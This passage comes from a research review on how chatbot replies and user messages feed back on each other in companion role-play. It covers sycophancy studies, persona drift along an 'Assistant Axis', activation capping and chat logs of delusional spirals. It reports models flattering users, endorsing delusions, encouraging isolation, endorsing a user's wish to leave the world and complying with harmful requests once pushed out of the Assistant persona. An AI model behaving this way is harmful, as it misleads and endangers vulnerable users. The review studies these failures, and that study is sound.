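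Kwon and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning is ordinary in-context learning with a reward field attached. They compare it to a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that models learn from examples in context almost as well when the examples' labels are random. But programming and science tasks differ from conversation in ways that could matter. For example, a reward of 0.2 is only a number, whereas a user's approval, such as "I love that you worry about me," is part of the story. Kwon and colleagues did not test models above 100 billion parameters. Song and colleagues found a larger role for rewards, possibly because they used different models and instructions.

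### The same line, followed by success or failure

The test that most resembles Nora's three replies involves software agents, which are models that carry out tasks by writing calls to other programs, for example to look up a contact. When a call fails, the software usually adds the call and an error message to the context and prompts the model to continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) took calls that were bound to fail and followed each one with a failure message, a success message or a bare acknowledgment.

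Among four possible next calls, the failed one had an average probability of 6% before the attempt and 54% after the model had seen it fail. The presence of the call in the context accounted for 83% of the increase in log probability. In five of the six models, the call was if anything slightly more likely after a failure message than after a success message. Gumaan suggests that the error messages made a repeat more likely by naming the tool and its inputs again. In a second set of tests, on repairing faulty programs, error messages did make the models less likely to repeat the faulty code, but having that code in the context had a far stronger effect in the opposite direction.

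Something similar could happen in role-play. If Nora writes that she doesn't want him telling her who she can see, her objection repeats the subject in the transcript. The comparison is loose, though, because Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and the larger models copied less. A failed call is also an exact string, while a controlling character can make the same demand in many different words.

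### What users reveal about themselves

In conversation, information about the user can change a model's answers considerably. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students to replace their usual chatbot with GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student kept a single conversation going throughout and sent an average of 90 queries.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile that summarized the student based on that conversation. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

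| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

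Approval doesn't explain these increases well. In three models, a memory profile had by far the largest effect, even though it summarizes the user and leaves out the model's earlier replies, which gives the model little to imitate and nothing for praise to reinforce. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the user's context. Some of the increase didn't depend on the user, since unrelated, machine-generated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

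The content of the conversation did matter when the models explained political issues. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, and having the conversation in context raised this match only when the model could infer those views correctly. This fits the view that the user's messages give the model information about what the user wants.

Emotional signals can have the same effect. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, showed seven models 200 posts from the same Reddit forum, both as someone else's story and as the user's own message. When a post appeared as the user's own message, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgments they had made about the narrator's conduct when it appeared as someone else's story.

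The researchers then added a note about how the user had recently been feeling. On average, the models withheld criticism 12.9 percentage points more often when the user was lonely and 10.3 points more often when the user was distressed. Joy also raised the rate, by 7.8 points, so negative feelings were not the only cause. On a second set of 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, the models often gave sad or distressed users evasive answers that neither agreed nor disagreed. The note barely changed Claude's responses on the first set, but Claude softened its judgments much more when users described their distress themselves.

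These experiments each tested a single answer to a post. The note about loneliness arrived before the model had said anything about the user's conduct, so it could not have rewarded a previous judgment. It changed which answer the model treated as suitable. Nora's reply to Adrian could work the same way. She tells him that she likes his question and that she feels cared for, so her reply might be a strong signal of what is suitable even if it doesn't act as a reward.

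A change in a user's mood can also make a model less agreeable. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed users' personal choices 85% of the time on the second turn. When the user's mood changed from joy to despair, the rate fell to 30% on the third turn, compared with 72% for users who were in despair throughout. The change of mood seems to have mattered more than the mood itself. But emotional wording did not generally make models more compliant. Models adopted the answer a user wanted 15.0% of the time when the user simply repeated it, and 13.2% of the time when the user made an emotional appeal.

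### Objecting to a line that stays in the transcript

If the presence of a line matters more than the reply to it, Nora's objection might weaken the pattern without removing it. In the experiment on repeated programs, showing the model the worst attempt increased repetition, and a low score undid only a quarter of that increase. Replacing the past attempts with written summaries lowered the rate of repeating any of them to about 12%, below the rate for a model that had seen only the problem.

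Real conversations contain similar cases. Huang and colleagues examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found 39 in which the model stuck to an earlier response after the user had corrected it or given new instructions. In one, a user moved a story to a new location and the model confused it with the old one. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier turns with unrelated text of the same length and left the user's messages unchanged, all 39 errors disappeared. Some would probably have disappeared if the model had just answered again, since the researchers reran only the replies that had gone wrong, but chance is unlikely to explain all 39.

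In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task bit by bit and the model failed, although it had solved the same task when given all the instructions at once. The researchers replaced one of the model's earlier turns with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged and let the model write the rest again. In 48.4% of 157 conversations with a clear right or wrong outcome, at least one such replacement turned failure into success.

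That figure overstates the influence of a typical turn, because the researchers tried several replacements per conversation and counted the conversation as a success if any of them worked. More than half of the replacements changed nothing, and about one in ten made the result worse. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 gave the same kind of result each time. Still, a single earlier turn can sometimes decide how a conversation ends, even when the user's words stay the same.

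A clear objection can still help. It gives the model much more information than a low score, and a well-trained model may stop at once. But if a companion continues after a refusal, as some Replika users reported, its earlier advances are still in its context, and the user can't remove their influence just by choosing better words.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above is enough to show whether a user's approval works as a reward in role-play. Kwon et al. and Gumaan varied the feedback, but on programs, science tasks and tool calls rather than role-play. Li, Li et al. kept the user's side fixed and changed the model's. The missing experiment is a role-play study that holds the model's turns fixed and varies only whether the user reciprocates, stays neutral or objects.

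*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) shows how precise such a test can be. Armstrong set a model's first answer to a question, such as whether chess is a sport, to yes in one transcript and no in the other. He then measured how the odds of a yes to a different question about chess changed. The transcripts differed by a single token, so nothing else could have caused the change. He repeated this for 3,600 pairs of questions in 22 open models. A role-play version would keep Adrian's line constant and change Nora's reply.

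The replies would need to be equally long and similar in wording, and a neutral one might mention the weather. Researchers would generate many continuations of each version, and raters who didn't know which reply had come before would score how controlling each one was from 1 to 10. The researchers would also need a version without the jealous question, to measure how much it contributes. Suppose, for illustration, that the next line scores 2 without the question, 4 with the question and a neutral reply, 4.5 after praise and 3.5 after an objection. The question would raise the score by 2 points, praise would add another half point, and an objection would take away half a point, leaving three quarters of the increase in place.

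Even a large difference between the effects of praise and neutral replies would not prove that praise works as a reward, because a warm reply also adds to the story. An upvote expresses approval but adds almost nothing to the story. If Adrian had asked a jealous question and told a joke, the experimenters could mark either one as upvoted. If upvotes work as rewards, the model should then produce more of whichever one was upvoted. If upvotes had no effect but affectionate replies had a strong one, the model would be responding to the direction of the scene.

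A similar distinction applies to objections. When Nora protests in character, the model's next line might get harsher, because her protest may fit a familiar plot in which a possessive man answers resistance with more pressure. When she steps out of the story to write that she is uncomfortable, that is a reason for the model to stop playing him. An experiment that mixed the two kinds of objection might find no average effect even though both had changed the model's behavior, because the changes could cancel out.

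The setting should also resemble a real companion app. In one of the models Armstrong tested, changing only the system prompt reversed how part of the network used the earlier answer, so results from a plain assistant might not hold for a model playing Adrian. The experiment should continue for several turns, with the same user messages in every version. If a simulated user could answer differently, the researchers could not separate the effect of the first reply from the effects of later ones.

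The result would affect the estimate of the loop gain, which counts only the influence that returns to the model through the user. If the model's lines were equally controlling after praise and after neutral replies, the gain at that step would be close to zero, even for a user who matched Adrian's intensity every time. Any escalation would then have to come from the model's own earlier lines, the character description or the model's training.

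## Drift away from the assistant persona, measured inside the model

The evidence discussed so far comes from what models write. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also look inside and measure what kind of character the model is playing as a conversation goes on. This matters for the feedback loop because a model learns most of its safe habits in post-training, as part of one character, the Assistant persona. If the model drifts away from that character, it may lose some of those habits.

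Before post-training, a model does not default to the assistant persona. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A version of Llama 3.1 without post-training continues the text as if it were a document, naming George W. Bush and then moving on to senators, gambling laws and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, responds like someone answering a question. It names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

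Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how firmly models stay in that second role.

### Activations and directions

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activations. These numbers can be treated as coordinates in a space with one dimension for each number. Some directions in this space correspond to recognizable traits, such as sycophancy. The further the activations lie along such a direction, the more the model's text tends to show that trait.

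The projection is the distance of the activations along a direction. Researchers compute it by multiplying the direction and the activations, both lists of numbers, entry by entry and adding up the results. With two numbers in each list instead of thousands, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (2, 1) give a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

### From 275 characters to one axis

Lu and colleagues studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five different instructions per role and the same 240 questions for every role. A second model judged which of the 1,200 responses per role were fully in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those responses. They also averaged the activations from the same questions when the model answered as itself. The Assistant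 Axis is the direction from the average character to the default Assistant.

Such a direction can be computed for any two groups of responses, even if the difference between them has little importance within the model. So Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the characters differ most, leaving out the default Assistant. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and analysts lie toward one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits toward the other. The default Assistant is almost at the far end of the professional side.

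Moving the activations along the axis also changes behavior. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, theatrical prose. (In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering like this acts as a change in a persona's prior.)

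The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues steered Gemma and Llama models that had not gone through post-training as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered toward the Assistant end, the models more often described supportive and professional work, such as therapy or consulting, and less often a religious purpose. Post-training apparently selects one region in a range of characters the model already has, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it ties the model to that region only loosely.

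### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation moves a model along the axis by having three other models play the users. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. Each pairing of models had 100 conversations per domain, with up to 15 turns each. The tested models had no system prompt and therefore no character to play.

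In coding conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis throughout. They were mostly stable in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted on some tasks, probably because the users wanted particular creative voices. In the therapy-like conversations and the discussions of AI, all three models moved toward the other end, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most when the subject was AI and its inner life.

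Lu and colleagues also grouped the user messages by meaning. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models close to the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a specific voice led to replies further from it. Nora's evening messages to Adrian are mostly of these last three kinds.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, though. They were told the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior", which could have led them to push harder than most people would. One of the invented philosophy users was a media artist who treats chats as collaborative world-building, so that part of the test was already close to role-play. A human inspected all the transcripts for naturalness, but Lu and colleagues say a study with human users is still needed to validate the drift.

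### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues' regression on 15,000 user messages bears most directly on the loop. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis and, separately, how far that was from the model's previous reply. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply.

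A message can predict the model's position on the axis without predicting the change in position, or the reverse. As an invented example, suppose a practical question always puts the model at 8 and an emotional disclosure always puts it at 3. The latest message then predicts the position perfectly but the change poorly, because a disclosure changes the position by −5 after a practical question and by 0 after another disclosure. If each disclosure instead lowered the position by one point, the message would predict the change perfectly, but the position would depend on how many disclosures had come before. The measured results look more like the first case.

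If the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, it can keep drifting only if the messages keep changing. One reply would then influence the next mainly through what the user says in response. Adrian's question makes Nora more likely to reassure him, and how the model was trained to respond to such reassurance largely determines where its position moves next.

On this account, changing the subject could also bring a model back to the assistant persona quickly. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for explanations and practical advice, and the activations gradually returned to the Assistant's normal range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

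But the regression does not rule out an effect of conversation history. Lu and colleagues point out that a user's message depends on the conversation before it, so its wording carries information about the model's earlier replies. The messages also came from four very different domains, so the topic alone, such as faulty code or a panic attack, might predict much of the model's position. The low R² for the change is also compatible with slow accumulation. If a model drifted by the same small amount at every turn, R² would not reflect it, because the change would not vary.

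Huang and colleagues did find an effect when they changed the model's earlier turns and kept the user's words the same. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that refusals and sycophancy tend to persist from one answer to the next and leave traces in the activations, though less so when the topic keeps jumping. (They had placed similar questions next to each other, which could explain part of the persistence.)

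Kirk and colleagues' results from everyday chats seem to show the opposite, since the model's own previous score was the better predictor. But they reduced each user message to a score for one trait, whereas an embedding retains much more of what a person wrote. To settle this, researchers would have to put the full message and the model's previous position into the same regression, and preferably vary each in an experiment.

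### Distance from the Assistant and harm

Moving away from the Assistant is not harmful in itself. To see how often it leads to harm, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 openings, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The model's position after the opening correlated with its rate of harmful answers at r = 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate between openings.

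Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. Farther from it, the rate depended on the character. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona allows a model to take on harmful traits but does not guarantee that it will.

The angel and the demon are a serious complication for companion apps. In Gemma, the romantic is among the five roles furthest toward the role-playing end, so Adrian would probably start far from the Assistant on the first evening, before any drift. He could then go from devoted to controlling without moving any further away. The axis could show that the model is playing a character, but it might not show that the character is getting worse. A direction for a specific trait, like those Chen and colleagues extracted in earlier work, might be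 more useful for that.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to hold models in place. Their method, activation capping, checks the projection at each token and corrects it if it has fallen too low:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units along the axis. In the two-number example, that moves the activations from (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4), which has a projection of 5. If the projection is already 7, the formula leaves the activations unchanged.

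The name is confusing because the operation sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the method to stop models from gaming their tasks, uses "floor" for a minimum and "cap" for a maximum.

Lu and colleagues tried different floors and layers in Qwen and Llama. The best settings corrected 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a floor close to the Assistant's average projection. On 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, these settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few settings improved some of them slightly.

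Many harmful responses remained. In the earlier tests, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35%. The prompts were also adversarial, unlike Nora's messages.

The case studies come closer to her situation. In one, a simulated user became convinced they were helping Qwen awaken. Qwen hedged at first, but as its projection fell, it began to call the user a pioneer and dismissed a family member's worries. In another, Qwen promised to be with an increasingly isolated user forever. Llama gradually took on the role of a romantic companion to a user in distress, and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

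Lu and colleagues replayed these conversations with the same user messages and the cap on. The capped models still offered emotional support, but they encouraged contact with other people and did not reinforce the delusion. Llama recognized the signs of a crisis that it had missed before. The researchers do not claim these were the best possible responses to someone at risk.

The replays included user messages that the drifting model had helped prompt, so the capped model had to respond to a user who had already escalated. This makes the test fairly demanding, but a replay can't show what the user would have written to a calmer model. The replays therefore test only one of the two factors in the loop gain, the model's response to the user.

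It is also uncertain how long an intervention like this keeps working when the user pushes the model in the opposite direction. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes conversations in which researchers steered a model toward one value, such as security, while the user favored an opposing one. In two of the three models, the steered value was strong early on but faded well before the end. A cap may last longer because it acts on every token, but a handful of replays isn't enough to show that it would keep working for months.

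### When the projection recovers and the behavior does not

Later work has complicated the finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions in which people had used AI agents, mostly for real software work. At various points they copied the session and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. A model in a fresh chat might say it has no preferences, whereas after a long session it might choose Python. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner, and the researchers compared it with an answer given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

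By this measure, coding sessions caused drift, including in Qwen 3 32B, one of Lu and colleagues' three models. The change was usually there at the first measurement and did not grow afterward. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had almost the same effect as the real history, so the kind of text in the context seems to have mattered more than the order of events. This drift is much milder than encouraging a delusion, and the size of the average gap depended heavily on the judge model.

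Ding and colleagues then steered Qwen back along the Assistant Axis. As they increased the dose, the projection recovered but the behavior did not, and the score fell by 0.24 points. A normal reading on the axis therefore does not guarantee normal behavior. However, they tested only a few doses at a single layer and added a fixed amount at every token. Lu and colleagues had found that capping needs several layers at once to have a useful effect, so the test does not refute their method.

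Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models, and the newest ones differ widely on Ding and colleagues' measure. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points out of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the Chinese and English axes had a similarity of only 0.62, where 1 would mean the same direction, so a floor fitted to English conversations may work less well in Chinese.

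### What a cap would do to a companion character

A coding assistant has little reason to stop being the Assistant, but a companion app sells characters other than the Assistant. With the floor near the Assistant's average, a cap would probably correct Adrian on most of his lines, including the harmless ones. The broker case suggests that some of the character might survive, since the capped Qwen still took on the role while refusing or redirecting the unethical requests. None of the four benchmarks measured the quality of role-play, so they don't show whether the character was still enjoyable.

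Pushing a model toward the Assistant could make it a worse storyteller. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identifies internal features that shift a model between the Assistant and its role-play personas, and suggests that they partly overlap with the features that separate the Assistant from storytelling in general. Standard tests might not reveal the damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering a model's persona can make its text less coherent in ways that scores for knowledge and fluency do not predict.

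The developer of a companion app could instead measure drift from the character's own starting point. They could record how far Adrian's early replies lie along directions for jealousy and control, and correct later replies only when they go beyond that range. Adrian could then stay slightly jealous without becoming more controlling. Lu and colleagues did not test this kind of limit, and it would work only if those directions tracked Adrian's behavior more reliably than the Assistant Axis tracked behavior in Ding and colleagues' test.

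## How the model's replies change the user

In the other half of the loop, Adrian's lines can change what Nora believes, wants and writes next. Most of the research concerns beliefs, because some people have become convinced of extraordinary things during long chats. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

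To test whether poor reasoning causes such a delusional spiral, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who reasons perfectly from whatever she hears.

### A perfect reasoner and a bot that aims to please

The simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is that they are, and she starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

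1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% convinced that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot draws two facts that she can't see, like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up.
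4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The parameter π sets the probability that a reply is sycophantic. The bot only supports whatever the user said last and isn't designed to convince her of either answer.

The update rule is

new belief in an answer ∝ old belief × probability of the report if that answer is true,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In the basic version, the user trusts the bot to be impartial. A report of danger is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. A report of safety divides them by 1.5. From 50%, one report of danger takes her to 60%, two to 69%, five to 88% and twelve to 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds, which takes twelve more misleading reports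 than accurate ones.

An impartial bot reports danger 40% of the time however worried she is, so her belief tends to drift back toward the truth. With a sycophantic bot, the chance depends on her own belief in the danger, p:

chance of a report of danger = π·p + (1 − π)·0.4

Her fear tends to grow once this chance exceeds one half, which happens when p is above 0.4 + 0.1/π. If half the replies are sycophantic, the turning point is 60%, and a single misleading report brings her to it. If a fifth are sycophantic, the turning point is 90%. Above the turning point, her own fear produces most of the evidence she takes as confirmation.

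The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened (the rate must be below 1%). When every reply was sycophantic, half the users spiraled and the other half became just as sure of the truth, because the bot's reports no longer depended on the facts. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. For comparison, Chandra and colleagues put the sycophancy of leading models at roughly 50% to 70%, based on 2025 tests.

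They also simulated a bot that invented facts at random rather than to please the user. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer at every value of π. False information therefore explains only part of the spiraling, and the rest comes from the way the bot's replies depend on what the user says.

### Selective truths and warned users

Limiting the bot to true statements made spirals rarer but did not prevent them, because a truthful sycophantic bot still chooses which of its two facts to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the probability that at least one of the two facts points to danger is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A user convinced of the false answer therefore hears support for it in 64% of sycophantic replies, compared with 40% of impartial ones, even though every reply is true. The rate of catastrophic spirals was again significantly higher once π reached 0.1.

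Warning the user helped more. A warned user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates that from its replies while trying to answer the question. Her risk of spiraling was much lower at every value of π, though still significantly above the impartial baseline from 0.1 to 0.5. It fell from 0.6 on because constant flattery is easy to notice. When a warned user talked to a truthful bot, spirals still rose above the baseline from π = 0.2. Warned users were more vulnerable to the truthful bot than to the one that made things up, probably because carefully chosen facts look more like honest reporting. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiraling.

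In the simulation, even a user who reasons carefully can spiral. The results can't be used to estimate how often real people spiral, because Chandra and colleagues chose the starting belief and the 60/40 odds arbitrarily. They report that other values change the rates but not the overall pattern. It matters more that the simulation assumes the user hears about vaccines only from the bot and counts every reply as new evidence, whereas a real person might discount repeated compliments.

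### Experiments with real people

In an experiment with 557 people, an ordinary chatbot had about the same effect on users as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and then received another example from an AI. With an unmodified version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. When the examples came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

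A larger experiment found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 areas, including investing, charitable giving and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, but the conversations still brought groups with opposing leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't make people more extreme than those who had no chat. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

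Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering answer contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. In the number game, by contrast, each reply added a single example, and the simulated bot also reports one fact at a time. A jealous character probably offers less information than either. When Adrian tells Nora that her friend never cared about her, he gives no argument for the claim and mentions nothing against it.

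### A model with two stable states

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat belief as a quantity that moves continuously, like a ball rolling in a landscape of one or two valleys. Let x be the log odds that the user gives to a false view, so that x = 0 means 50% and a positive x means leaning toward it. When the user has no natural bias either way, their equation becomes

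dx/dt = a·x − 2r·sinh(x) − e.

The left side is the speed at which the belief changes. The term a·x is the feedback, which pushes the user further in whichever direction she already leans. Its strength, a, is how closely the bot echoes her multiplied by how much she responds to flattery. The second term is her tendency to return to doubt, at a rate r. Sinh(x) is almost equal to x when x is small but grows much faster when x is large, so this tendency eventually stops the belief from becoming more extreme. The last term, e, is the push of outside evidence against the false view.

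Without outside evidence, the equation near x = 0 is approximately dx/dt = (a − 2r)·x. If a is below 2r, a slight leaning fades and the user returns to 50%. Above 2r, the leaning grows until she settles in one of two stable states, one on each side. With r = 0.5, a value that Ghosh and colleagues use in their plots, the threshold is a = 1. Solving the equation for a few values gives:

| Feedback a | Belief in the false view settles at | Outside evidence needed to dislodge a convinced user |
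|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | none |
| 1.5 | 16% or 84% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 10% or 90% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6% or 94% | 2.46 |

The units of evidence are arbitrary, but the rows can be compared with each other. Any steady evidence, however weak, will move a user who is still at exactly 50% toward the truth. Once she has settled into the false view, the same evidence may not change her mind, and doubling the feedback from 1.5 to 3 makes the amount of evidence needed more than seven times as large. If people behave as this equation predicts, a friend's doubts in the first week could influence her more than much stronger doubts a month later.

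Nobody has shown that a model's replies change real users in the way the equation describes. Ghosh and colleagues assumed the value of every parameter, including the user's rates of moving toward and away from the false view, both parts of the feedback, the weight she gives to sources, and the sources' reliability and noise. They fitted none of these to data from users, so a company couldn't look up the threshold for its own product. The quantity a is also different from the loop gain. The equation can't show whether warnings work, because Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user by setting her response to flattery close to zero, which removes the feedback by assumption. The warned user of Chandra and colleagues remained at some risk.

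In both models, the bot's tendency to flatter stays fixed. It changes in work by Gallacher, where a satisfied user makes the bot more sycophantic, which speeds up the spiral. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), which adds other people's influence to the two-state model, describes this work.

### Chat logs from 19 people

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026, a team led by Jared Moore of Stanford examined real conversations that had gone badly. The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. After excluding logs without signs of delusion, they had 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Two participants supplied almost half the messages. Where the researchers knew which model people had used, it was mostly GPT-4o, an OpenAI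 model from 2024.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior, covering sycophancy, relationships, delusions, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. A Gemini model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. The researchers checked 560 of the model's labels by hand and found moderate agreement overall between its judgments and their own.

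On average across the 19 users, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. In one, it told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. But Gemini's labels for these messages are among the least reliable in the study. In a check of 20 messages, Gemini applied the label to 13, and most human raters agreed in only four of those. The raters also barely agreed with one another. If the same error rate held throughout, the true figure would be about 12%, but 20 messages are far too few for a proper correction.

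The labels for romance and sentience were more accurate. Raters confirmed 11 of 12 messages labeled as the chatbot expressing romantic interest and 13 of 14 labeled as it implying sentience. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

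These numbers fit a loop in which affection brings more affection and keeps people talking. They also fit a simpler explanation, that some conversations are romantic throughout and people who enjoy them stay longer. The analysis adjusted for how far along the conversation was, but not for its type.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in the same 19 logs to estimate who influenced whom. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from all the earlier messages that did, with an influence that fades over time:

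| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average effect on log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

An average effect of 0.38 multiplies the odds of another delusional message by about 1.5, and 1.09 multiplies them by about 3. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect on what it said next, much as Kirk and colleagues found in everyday chats. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the users' 15.3%.

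When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fit the logs significantly worse. This is evidence that these chatbots did more than echo their users, but it doesn't prove that they changed anyone's mind. One message can help predict the next because both are about the same subject. An experiment could test the effect more directly, but deliberately prolonging someone's delusion would be unethical.

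The logs come from nineteen people who came forward because a chatbot had harmed them, so they can't show how common delusional spirals are or what sets them apart. There was no comparison group, and the chatbot may have praised thousands of other users as much without any of them losing touch with reality. The logs also can't show what would have happened to these people without a chatbot. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who reported such spirals. Many of the people in the logs also gave interviews, and their accounts matched what they had written, which makes the record more trustworthy but doesn't correct for how the people were selected.

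### From false beliefs to fictional scenes

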